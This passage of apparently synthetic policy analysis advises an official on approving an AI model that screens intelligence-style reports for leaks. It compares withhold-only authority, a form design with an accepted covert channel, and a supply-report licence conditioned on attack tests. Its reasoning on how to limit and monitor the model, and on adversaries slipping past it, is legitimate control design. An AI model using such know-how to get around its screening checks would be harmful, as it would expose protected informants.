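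The official can also approve the model if it can only withhold reports. A failure of the model then cannot release a report that reviewers would have stopped, unless they grow careless because they rely on it. However, this arrangement saves only about one hour of labour a day, because reviewers spend 24 fewer hours reading reports but 23 hours rechecking the 140 that the model withheld. Urgent reports should go straight to a person if the model withholds them.

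The form design deserves approval once three conditions hold: the developer has a machine-checked proof of the form checker, the owners of the information have accepted in writing the possible warnings and the covert channel, and the model has filled in 3,000 forms without an error. Meeting the last condition takes only ten days at 300 forms a day, because every form tests accuracy, whereas only one report in ten tests for leaks. The approval should end whenever somebody changes the lists.

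The official should refuse the developer's request for full authority over free text, even though reviewers may leak more reports by accident. If reviewers miss 2% of protected reports, they leak about 730 a year, while a model at the 0.1% limit would leak about 37. But that limit covers only ordinary reports, and the people most likely to want an informant's name are insiders and saboteurs. The official can also get most of the reduction in accidental leaks from a model that can only withhold.

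The limited licence for supply reports is a reasonable experiment, provided that attack tests on those reports find no easy way to get past the model. It would save about 28 hours a day, after subtracting the time needed for the sample and for rechecking what the model withholds. If the licence is renewed twice, the developer could apply to add a second kind of report, which would need its own 60 days of full reading.
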